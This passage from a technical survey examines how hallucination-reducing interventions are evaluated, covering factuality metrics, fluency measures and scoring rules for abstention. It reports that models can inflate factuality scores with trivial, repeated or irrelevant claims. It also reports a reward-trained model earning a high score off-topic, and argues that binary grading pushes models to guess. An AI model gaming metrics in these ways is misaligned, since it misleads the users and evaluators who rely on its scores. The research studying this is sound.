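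Amatya and colleagues show how much this convention matters. Depending on which models they included in the collection, the median for biographies ranged from 5 to 29, and the original model's F1@K on the same biographies ranged from 0.442 to 0.331. They fixed K at 20, where one method had a small but statistically significant advantage over the original model after they removed irrelevant claims. The advantage was no longer significant at K = 23.

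F1@K also encourages guessing when an answer is short. When S is at most K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current F1@K. After the intervention in the example, F1@20 is 0.60, so adding a guess that is wrong two times out of three would slightly raise the expected score. Once the answer has K supported claims, an extra claim helps only if it is more reliable than the average claim already there. An evaluator who chooses a large K therefore tolerates many extra errors for the sake of detail, probably without meaning to.

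K isn't arbitrary when the prompt specifies which claims to include. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) considers tasks where the model must include every claim on a supplied list and add no others, so recall can be measured against that list. Most requests don't come with a list, but researchers have tried to build lists for those too.

A list can also distinguish important facts from minor ones. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that says nothing false but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Precision and F1@K would treat that omission like any other. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes collecting facts from documents retrieved for the question, then measuring how many the answer covers, with more weight on the important ones. If none of those documents contains a fact, the model gets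 no credit for including it.

Matching an answer to the list is also hard. *LongRecall* (2025) explains that several claims may jointly cover one reference fact, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional claim. An answer with ten claims has over a thousand combinations.

The VITAL metrics in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) weight claims by importance for both precision and recall. The researchers tested them on answers with key information missing or wrong. For questions with a single main answer, VITAL recall fell from 52.4% for normal answers to 27.5% when the key information was missing. VITAL precision barely changed when the information was missing, from 72.8% to 72.2%, but fell to 48.7% when it was wrong. Evaluators therefore need both precision and recall, even when they weight claims by importance.

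### Trivial, repeated and irrelevant claims

Ordinary precision treats all claims equally, so a model can score well by making claims that are hard to get wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times.

They tested the extent of this by fine-tuning two models to write bad biographies on purpose. One version of each model wrote trivial statements, and another repeated easy facts in different words. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 54.0% on FActScore when it wrote normally, 83.0% when it wrote trivialities and 78.0% when it repeated itself. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% with trivialities, though only 35.4% with repetition, perhaps because it had learned too few facts to repeat. Mistral's SAFE score also rose, from 61.7% to 84.8% with trivial text and 80.6% with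 repetitive text.

In a second experiment, the team deliberately falsified some of the supported claims in normal biographies, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these additions, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals. This matters for interventions that cause repetition, such as strong activation steering, because a model that keeps repeating a true sentence becomes much less fluent but may score higher on precision.

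CORE, the proposed repair, filters claims before they are checked. It keeps the most informative set of claims in which none follows from another. A claim counts as informative if it would surprise someone who knew only bland facts, such as that the subject is a person and exists. CORE would drop one of "Adil Rami is a footballer" and "Adil Rami plays in a football league" if one implied the other. With CORE, Mistral's FActScore was 49.6% for normal biographies, 36.2% for trivial ones and 21.9% for repetitive ones, while GPT-2's score for trivial biographies fell to under 1%. CORE uses other language models to decide which claims follow from others, so it adds errors of its own. It also lowered SAFE's score for normal medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and scores with and without it are not comparable.

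The problem also occurs when nobody is trying to cause it. Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained with FactGRPO, which rewards supported claims, for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin. The model said it might not have any information about him, then described the Shaolin Temple in China. This response scored 0.84 on the factual part of the reward, where the maximum is just under 1. Except for FAITH, every model they tested, including the original, put supported but irrelevant claims in over a third of its biographies. When an LLM judge filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on other factual requests. The judge sometimes removed relevant claims as well, so irrelevant claims probably inflate precision by less than these drops suggest.

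### How splitting changes the score

Two reasonable ways of splitting a text into claims can give different scores. The Curie example scored 50% because one of its two claims, "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics", was false. A finer split could turn this claim into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in Physics" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911". Both are true, since she won the Physics prize in 1903 and the Chemistry prize in 1911. The text would then have three supported claims and score 100%, even though it still contains the error.

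Finer splitting can also reverse a comparison based on F1@K, so a value of K is meaningful only with the splitter it was chosen for. Suppose a different splitter divides every claim in the worked example in two, and each half keeps the original label. Precision remains 70% for the baseline and 90% after the intervention. But the altered model now has 18 supported claims instead of 9, so its recall at K = 20 doubles and its F1@K rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The baseline already had full recall, so its F1@K stays at 0.82.

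Splitters are also inconsistent from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times. In a sample of 300 extracted claims, two human checkers agreed that 24 were not actually claims. Scores also depend on how the metric treats replies without claims. FAITH's replies to general factual requests were so short that most contained no claims, and VeriScore scored those as zero. FAITH's precision was 10.1% under that rule and 78.1% when the researchers excluded the replies without claims.

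Changing the splitter can affect the scores of some texts much more than others. When Jiang and colleagues replaced FActScore's splitting instructions with a set based on linguistic theory, the score for Mistral's normal biographies changed only from 54.0% to 53.9%, but the score for its trivial biographies fell from 83.0% to 75.9%. Because the trivial biographies are the worse writing, the choice of splitter could distort a comparison between a damaged model and an undamaged one.

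Evaluators often reply that absolute scores don't matter as long as the ranking holds. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) provides some support for this. It used openly available models instead of the original software's commercial ones to split and check biographies from ten systems. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, but the order of the ten systems stayed the same, and the correlation with the original scores was above 0.99.

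The ten systems' original scores ranged widely, though, from 17.3% to 73.1%. The order was less reliable when two systems had close scores. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT by 1.5 points in one of the two original configurations and lost by half a point in the other. An intervention often changes a score by only a few points, so evaluating one is more like comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT than ranking all ten systems. It is safest to use the same splitter throughout, and to repeat the scoring with another one if the difference is small.

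### True claims that tell a false story

As the Curie example suggests, a text can mislead even if every claim taken from it is true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied this with people who share a name. One model was given Wikipedia passages about two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer and an American football figure. It wrote a single biography that combined the swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the football figure's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

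Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names, with an average of 4.6 people per name. Their revised metric, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, finds the one Wikipedia subject who best fits the group, and checks the whole group against that subject's page. A biography of the historian John Hemming that included a school and a physics degree from two other John Hemmings scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. With human checkers, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for the models that mixed people up. This could matter for interventions that add search results to the prompt, because a search for a common name often returns several people.

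The order of events can mislead too. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a story in which Mike is violent, he and Amy break up, and she then goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, which shifts the blame to Amy even though every event is real.

To test metrics on this, Zheng and colleagues took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model rewrote them as a smooth story in the new order. People checked a sample and found that nearly all the rewritten summaries kept the original events but changed the meaning. The researchers then estimated how often a metric would score the original summary above the misleading one. FActScore did so 50.45% of the time, compared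 with 50% for guessing. A better fact-checker probably wouldn't help much, because both summaries contain the same facts and FActScore ignores their order.

Their own metric, DoveScore, checks the claims and also compares the order of events in the summary with the order in the source. It reached 65.25%, which is better but still poor. Asking the same model, GPT-4o mini, to compare the whole summary with the source achieved 64.23%, so splitting the text and adding the order back gained only about one percentage point. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a current one might do considerably better at both. For texts where the order of events matters, it seems worth having a judge read the whole text as well as scoring the separate claims.

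## Scoring fluency

Evaluators can ask people or an LLM judge to rate fluency, but many studies of activation steering use perplexity, which is cheaper. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a drop in quality can make a text more predictable.

### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, a language model reads a finished text from left to right and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. If the text has N tokens with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

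perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N]

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.01, or about 3.2. On average, this is equivalent to choosing among about 3.2 equally likely tokens at each step. If the last token had a probability of only 0.001, the perplexity would be 10. The minimum perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model assigns every token a probability of 1.

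Garbled text tends to have high perplexity because it usually contains tokens that a competent model doesn't expect. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee fluency, though. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 25.4 for real web text, far higher values for text close to random noise, and far lower values for highly repetitive text. Evaluators should therefore look for a value near that of ordinary text rather than the lowest value.

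That ordinary value depends on the set-up, so perplexities from different papers are rarely comparable. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15.14 for passages from the same web collection, using a larger version of GPT-2 and longer passages. The method of averaging also affects the result. If two equally long texts have perplexities of 4 and 100, the mean is 52, but pooling all their tokens before applying the formula gives 20.

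### Which model does the scoring

The altered model is a poor choice for scoring the fluency of its own text. If an intervention raises the probability the model assigns to certain phrases, the model will both produce those phrases more often and give them better scores, even if the text is no more fluent.

A second option is to score the text with the original model, with the intervention switched off. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, after steering a small Llama model to emphasise values such as social justice. Mean perplexity was 2.27 without steering, 2.48 with ordinary steering and 2.60 with their improved version. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the same answers at 4.16, 3.98 and 4.00 out of 5. Both kinds of steering therefore seem to have reduced fluency slightly, but the improved version had a higher perplexity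 than ordinary steering without getting a lower rating. The original model assigns high probability to text in its own style, so any change of style can raise perplexity, even if it improves the text. Pan and colleagues accordingly call their perplexities a relative measure.

An outside model avoids both problems but has its own biases. GPT-2, for example, dates from 2019 and may assign low probability to text in the style of a modern chatbot. *A Coin Flip Per Token* uses GPT-2, while *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) uses the newer OLMo2-13B. An outside model is probably the best default if it scores text from both the altered and the unaltered model.

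### Cross-entropy on ordinary text and KL divergence

The logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens. Evaluators can compute it on human-written text, such as a fixed collection of web pages, instead of on the model's output. They then check whether the altered model predicts that text worse than the original did. The attention-head edit that Huang re-examined did worse on this kind of test.

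Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why cross-entropy means different things for human and generated text. For human text P and a model R, it splits into two parts:

H(P, R) = H(P) + KL(P‖R)

H(P) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which does not depend on the model. KL(P‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. So if cross-entropy rises on a fixed collection of text, the model must be predicting that text less well.

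When a scoring model R evaluates generated text G, the cross-entropy is H(G, R) = H(G) + KL(G‖R). The first term, H(G), depends on the model under test and falls when that model's outputs become less varied. A model gets the best possible score by always producing the one text to which R assigns the highest probability.

Evaluators also use KL divergence to compare the altered model directly with the original. For next-token probabilities P and Q, it is the sum of P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)] over all tokens x, and it is zero when P and Q are identical. Suppose the original model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" 45% each as the capital of Australia, with 10% for everything else. One intervention changes this to 80% for "Canberra" and 10% for "Sydney", and another does the reverse. The divergence of the altered probabilities from the original ones is 0.31 in both cases, even though only the first intervention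 makes the answer true more often. The second makes it false more often, and neither makes the sentence less fluent.

KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether it has improved. Cross-entropy on ordinary text has a similar limitation. A model that has learned to answer in short, plain sentences may predict web pages less well, even though its own answers read better. Cross-entropy can also miss real damage. The model always continues from human-written text, never from its own mistakes, so the test can't detect a tendency to fall into loops.

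Small changes in token probabilities can accompany a large rise in the perplexity of the finished text. Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, altered the token scores of TinyLlama-1.1B using word statistics from *Don Quixote*, news headlines or scientific abstracts. At full strength, Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of one bit, reached only 0.064 bits for *Don Quixote* and 0.053 for the headlines. Yet mean perplexity under the original model rose from 43.4 without the intervention to above 2,400 for *Don Quixote* and about 25,000 for the headlines, which had the smaller divergence.

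### Counting repeated words

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. Macocco and colleagues compare five texts, one of which consists of "Carrots are carrot" written six times. It has 18 words but only three different ones, so its ratio is 3/18, or 0.17. Its perplexity is the lowest of the five, at 4.29, because the repeats are easy to predict. The highest perplexity, 50.31, belongs to "What is the sound of the carrot?", a well-formed sentence with a ratio of 6/7, or 0.86. Its perplexity is high because it is short, which gives the scoring model little context, and because its topic is unusual.

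The type-token ratio depends on length, since words such as "the" recur in any long text. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one way of steering a model towards compassion lengthened its responses from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The ratio would probably fall even if the writing stayed as good. To make the comparison fair, the researchers computed cross-entropy on only the first 50 tokens of each response. Limiting the ratio to the same number of tokens would also work, but it would miss any repetition that starts later.

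The ratio also does not depend on word order. The garbled sentence about Canberra in the first section has seven distinct words out of ten, and rearranging its words into good English would not change the ratio.

A more specific measure is the share of three- or four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) controls for length by counting within windows of 128 tokens. A window contains 125 overlapping four-token sequences, so if 100 of them are distinct, the repetition rate is 1 − 100/125, or 20%. The unaltered model's rate is the right baseline, because good writing also repeats some phrases.

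Token entropy, another common measure, describes how evenly a text spreads its tokens over its vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues show how it can fail by damaging collections of 512 texts in controlled ways. In one collection, the second half of each text repeated the first. Perplexity fell from 15.14 to 4.63, which would normally look like a large improvement, and entropy fell by only 3%. Duplicating a passage doesn't change the relative frequencies of its words, so it has little effect on entropy. Counting repeated sequences over the whole text would reveal the duplication, but counting within 128-token windows would not, because the copies were 511 tokens apart.

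Average scores can also look normal when the texts are damaged. The team mixed 205 texts that repeated themselves with 307 that they had stitched together from unrelated passages. The first group had unusually low entropy and the second unusually high, and the average entropy of the mix was 5.437, almost the same as the 5.443 of real text. Looking at the spread of scores and reading some of the texts at both extremes can help reveal such damage.

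### Grammar classifiers

An acceptability classifier is a small model trained to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A common training set is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a collection of labeled example sentences from the linguistics literature. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, use such a classifier to decide how far they can steer a model's personality. The classifier scores each text from 0 to 1, and they count a text as fluent if it scores 0.95 or above. They increase the intervention strength until the output fails this test. Using a commercial LLM judge at every step of this open-ended search would have been expensive.

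The classifier can detect the scrambled word order that the type-token ratio misses, but a classifier trained on single sentences is less suited to judging whether sentences belong together. Blas and colleagues print an essay about *Finding Nemo* that a Llama model wrote while they switched it between three personality traits, and they describe the segments as smoothly connected. In the essay, Nemo's father becomes a sadist who enjoys his son's suffering, then sets out to rescue him. The father's name also changes from Marlin to Martin. Most of the sentences are grammatical, so whether the essay is fluent depends on whether the definition of fluency includes how sentences fit together. Belz and colleagues found that evaluations disagree on this kind of question.

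Long texts can exceed a classifier's input limit. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* applies an acceptability classifier to texts of 1,024 tokens, but the classifier cuts off its input at roughly half that length. Repetition often starts late in a text, in the part this classifier doesn't process.

### MAUVE

The measures so far score one text at a time, so a model can score well by producing the same good text for every prompt. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that if evaluators minimise average perplexity while requiring a certain average entropy, a model can achieve the best result by endlessly repeating two fluent, varied documents.

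MAUVE, which Krishna Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares whole collections of human and generated texts instead. A language model first converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. A clustering program then groups similar texts, and MAUVE compares how the human and generated texts are distributed over these groups. The score falls if the model being tested writes texts unlike any in the human collection, or if it never writes some kinds of text that people do. A score near 1 means the two collections are very similar.

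Franca and Tong demonstrate the advantage with a program that has learned nothing about grammar. It repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in order, starting with a comma, "the" and a full stop. Its output has a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real text, and a higher token entropy than real text. Perplexity is probably low because the scoring model can predict the list once it has seen it. The program's output has a MAUVE score of 0.004, compared with 0.896 for a trained model. Jiang and colleagues found that MAUVE also detected a collection made of 512 copies of one passage, which had a perplexity of just 6.43. Their results for other kinds of damage varied with the kind of damage and with the model that converted the texts into numbers.

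MAUVE needs a suitable body of human text, which may not exist. Macocco and colleagues decided against it because they would have needed human writing on every concept in their study, in every appropriate style. An evaluator testing an intervention against hallucination would want human answers to the same questions. Even then, the score might fall because the altered model gives shorter or more cautious answers than people do. Using the original model's answers in place of human text would be easier, but the score would then measure how much the model's output had changed, as KL divergence does.

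### LLM judges and the Macocco study

An LLM judge can assess grammar, repetition and naturalness together, and the evaluator can tell it what to ignore. Pan and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to rate only the quality of the writing and disregard the content. By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a combined score for fluency and format. That score falls at high steering strengths, but readers can't tell from it which of the two got worse.

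Macocco and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between a fluency judge and less resource-intensive measures. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B and three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters). The instruction-tuned versions have had further training to follow requests. The team tried to make these models write about a chosen concept through prompting, fine-tuning and three forms of activation steering: inference-time intervention (ITI), contrastive activation addition (CAA) and Linear AcT.

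The experiment covered 60 concepts, including carrots, golf and kidneys. Each model wrote 1,000 short texts for every combination of method and concept, in reply to general prompts such as "Describe a place". In a separate experiment, the team used the same five methods to make the models less toxic.

The judge, OLMo2-32B, rated fluency as 0 (very unnatural), 1 (noticeable errors or awkward phrasing) or 2 (almost perfect). The researchers instructed it to disregard informativeness, relevance and coherence with the wider context. They asked for the rating before any explanation. Ratings produced in this order agreed better with human ratings than those produced after an explanation, and they took less compute.

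To check the judge, the researchers rated 1,200 randomly chosen texts without knowing which model or method had produced them. Their fluency ratings matched the judge's on 1,004 texts, differed by one point on 169 and differed by two points on 15. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. On 30 texts that all the researchers rated, their average agreement with each other was 0.82 across all the qualities they judged. The judge is therefore usable, but it agrees with the researchers less than they agree with one another.

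When steering successfully injected the concept into a base model's text, the text usually became much less fluent, often because the model kept repeating the concept. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent, but mainly because steering hardly affected them. Prompting and fine-tuning injected concepts with less loss of fluency, though steering was better at reducing toxicity.

The team averaged each score for every combination of model and method, including the models without intervention, which gave 48 averages. They used Spearman's correlation to compare how the scores ranked these combinations. It is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 for no consistent relationship. Perplexity had a correlation of 0 with judged fluency, whereas the correlation would be strongly negative if low perplexity indicated fluent writing. The type-token ratio had a correlation of 0.81, the highest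 among the measures that take little compute.

Perplexity did not reliably separate fluent text from anomalous text. It was low for fluent text, but also for loops like the one about carrots. Some anomalous text had high perplexity, but so did the ornate prose of fine-tuned models, such as a description of rustling fabric as "the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

These results don't show that evaluators should replace perplexity with the type-token ratio. The judge's instructions named repetition as an example of unnatural text, which made some agreement between its scores and the ratio likely from the start. The 48 averages also mix different models, and perplexity might do better when an evaluator compares one model with an altered version of itself, as is usual. Most importantly, the fluency correlations come from the concept-injection experiments, and the study did not test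 any intervention against hallucination. Pushing a model to write about carrots makes it repeat "carrot", but an intervention against hallucination might instead produce stiff or fragmentary text with many different words. Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that the ratio will be sensitive enough for methods that do subtler damage.

### A theorem about confident mistakes

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can be almost perfect when a model's answer is wrong. Their proof concerns a simple task in which the model has to copy a string of zeros and ones exactly. Perplexity here depends on the probabilities the model gives to the correct bits.

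Suppose a model can confidently copy a certain string however long it gets. The theorem says that, once the string is long enough, there is another string that the model copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. It applies to models of the usual decoder-only kind whose way of encoding word positions meets a technical condition, which most current methods do. The basic version also assumes greedy decoding. The argument has three steps:

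1. Changing one bit of a very long input barely changes the model's output probabilities.
2. The model therefore responds to the changed string by copying the original one, and gets the changed bit wrong.
3. Perplexity averages over all the bits, so the penalty for one mistake shrinks as the string grows.

For example, if a model copying a string gives the correct bit a probability of 0.999 in 999 places and 0.001 in one, the copy is wrong even though the perplexity is about 1.008, close to the minimum of 1. The researchers saw the predicted pattern in Gemma 3 4B when they compared strings of 0s with strings that ended in a single 1, although the results were noisy.

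They also show that perplexity can favour the less accurate of two models. In a simple case with two possible answers, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident has a perplexity of 1.65. A model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a worse perplexity of 2.01, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The carrot text, not the theorem, is the evidence that disfluent text can have low perplexity. The theorem is about strings of bits, which cannot be well or badly written. It is more relevant to factuality. A single wrong name in a long biography may barely change its perplexity, so a good perplexity score is no evidence that an intervention has kept the facts right.

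### Perplexity as a cheap alarm

Still, it is reasonable to compute perplexity. It takes little compute and needs no human ratings, and a very large rise usually means something has gone badly wrong. Researchers often have to try many intervention strengths, and they can use perplexity to rule out the worst before paying for a judge to score the rest.

Some steering studies from 2026 support this use. In Ahmed's experiment with *Don Quixote*, mean perplexity rose from 43.4 to more than 1,500 at 80% of full strength, and the outputs at high strengths were often incoherent or repetitive. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, perplexity under GPT-2 rose steadily as the researchers steered a larger share of the tokens. Repetition rose too, so in that case the more repetitive text did not score as more fluent. Neither study tested hallucination, but a similar loss of fluency would be just as unwelcome in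 work to reduce it.

An alarm that responds only to high perplexity would have missed two repetitive texts in Ahmed's study. Without the intervention, the model continued one prompt with a fluent story about a friend's visit, and the text had a perplexity of 1.9. With the intervention at 40% of full strength, the model kept returning to the rain on the narrator's skin and the salt on her lips, and perplexity fell to 1.4. At 60%, it wrote a scene in which a character says "You're welcome" over and over, with a perplexity of 1.7.

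The mean of 43.4 is also far above the 1.9 of that story, so a few very unpredictable texts probably dominate the average. Reporting the median as well would help. A better check would flag large changes in each text's score, in either direction, and count repeated sequences.

A steering strength that passes every fluency check may still increase the number of false statements. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), researchers steered models as they wrote summaries. At high strengths, the models invented facts that suited the steering, such as details to match a requested sentiment. They fell into repetitive loops only at even higher strengths.

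### Damage that each metric can miss

The following made-up cases show at least one kind of bad writing that could escape each metric.

| Metric | Damaged text | Why the metric can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | "Canberra is the capital. Canberra is the capital. Canberra is the capital." | The second and third sentences are easy to predict. |
| Cross-entropy on ordinary text | The same loop, in the model's own answer | The model only has to continue text that people wrote. |
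| KL divergence from the original model | A rambling answer that the original model would also have given | Nothing has changed. |
| Type-token ratio | "Seat government the since been 1927 has Canberra of" | All nine words are different, so the ratio is 1. |
| Repeated four-word sequences | "Canberra is the capital. The capital is Canberra. It is Canberra that is the capital." | No four-word sequence occurs twice. |
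| Acceptability classifier, applied to each sentence | "Canberra is the capital. He therefore bought the smaller boat." | Each sentence is grammatical. |
| MAUVE | Three garbled answers among 500 good ones | They barely change the collection as a whole. |
| LLM judge with a scale from 0 to 2 | "Canberra is the city which is the capital city of the country of Australia." | The sentence is stiff but correct, and may still get a 2. |

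## Answers withheld, shortened or made vague

An intervention can reduce hallucination simply by making the model say less, and fluency metrics usually miss this. "I have no comment" is grammatical and repeats no words, and a judge told to ignore informativeness, like the one in the Macocco study, has no reason to mark it down. Shortening an answer may also raise its fluency score, because the model may stop before it starts repeating itself.

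### Coverage and two error rates

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers. Selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. Error per question asked also counts wrong answers, but divides them by all the questions, including those the model declined. A simple identity links the three:

error per question asked = coverage × selective error

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions. The baseline model answers all of them and gets 60 right. With intervention A, the model declines 40 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. With intervention B, it answers all 100 and gets 70 right.

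| | Baseline | Intervention A | Intervention B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 45 | 70 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Selective error | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Error per question asked | 40% | 15% | 30% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −60 | 0 | −20 |

Intervention A has the lowest error on both measures, but it also gives 15 fewer right answers than the baseline.

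Error per question asked can fall even if the model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. If the baseline declined 40 of its 100 questions at random, it would keep about 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Its error per question asked would drop from 40% to 24%, while its selective error would stay at 40%. Selective error can also mislead, because a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 0%. Both figures are hard to interpret without the coverage.

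If intervention A leaves the remaining answers unchanged, it must have withheld 25 wrong answers and 15 right ones. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024) scores abstention with two ratios. Precision is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, and recall is the share of questions it would have got wrong that it declined. Both are 25/40, or 62.5%, for intervention A. Both ratios depend on how the model would have answered the questions it declined, and the evaluator can use the baseline's answers in place of those missing answers.

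Published hallucination rates use different denominators, and papers often do little to point this out. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about people, places and other entities, divides by all questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.0% and Gemma's was 58.7%. The whole difference comes from abstention, since Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Dividing by answered questions instead would give selective errors of about 44% and 60%. Some other models declined far more often, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half of the questions.

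A model that often declines to answer may just be reluctant in general. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that do not exist, so declining is the right response. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 7.3% of these questions, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3. But the models that declined most often for invented concepts also tended to decline more often for real ones. An evaluator can check for this by counting the questions that the model answered correctly before the intervention but declines to answer after it.

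### Penalties for wrong answers

One way to weigh errors against refusals is to give one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, intervention B comes first in the example, followed by intervention A and the baseline. With a penalty of 3, intervention A comes first. The two interventions tie at 20 points when the penalty is 5/3. The right penalty can't be determined from the 100 answers because it depends on what happens to someone who believes a wrong answer, which differs between a pub quiz and a question about drug doses.

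At a penalty of 3, intervention A, the best of the three versions, scores exactly zero, the same as a model that declines every question.

Most benchmarks count right answers and don't penalize wrong ones, which gives B 70, the baseline 60 and A 45. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading helps hallucination persist. If a model has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Developers who train and select models for high benchmark scores will therefore tend to get models that guess.

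Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge with a ten-point scale, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers doubt that new hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks favour guessing.

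Their proposal is to add a confidence target t to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% to a penalty of 9. For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. This also explains why intervention A breaks even at a penalty of 3, since exactly 75% of its answers are right.

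Unless the prompt states the target, a model has no information about how cautious to be, and which model scores best will depend on how strict the hidden penalty is. If the target is stated, a single model could do well at every level by adjusting when it answers, and evaluators could test whether it does so.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but it is not an experiment and doesn't establish how much of the remaining hallucination comes from grading rather than from other causes, such as errors in the training data. It does reveal a problem for evaluators, who often use general benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro to check that a model has kept its abilities after an intervention. If the intervention teaches the model to admit ignorance, its score will fall, and evaluators may conclude that the model has become less capable.

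### The denominator in AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search tools, and the prompt states that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

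The main score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues point this out and add that no real model came close to declining everything. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

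The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so the rate estimates how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This differs from both the share of the model's answers that are wrong and the share of all questions that it gets wrong.

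In the worked example, the baseline's hallucination rate is 40/40, or 100%. Intervention A lowers it to 15/55, or 27%. Intervention B replaces ten errors with right answers, but its rate is 30/30, still 100%. Any model that attempts every question and gets no partial credit will score 100%, even if it answers most of them correctly.

The difference is large for real models too. On the current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest main score (67), so it must have answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because that rate is a share of only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate (26%) but an accuracy of only 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, which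 is more than it answered correctly and nearly twice Fable's share. The two results come from different versions of the test, but the newer version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

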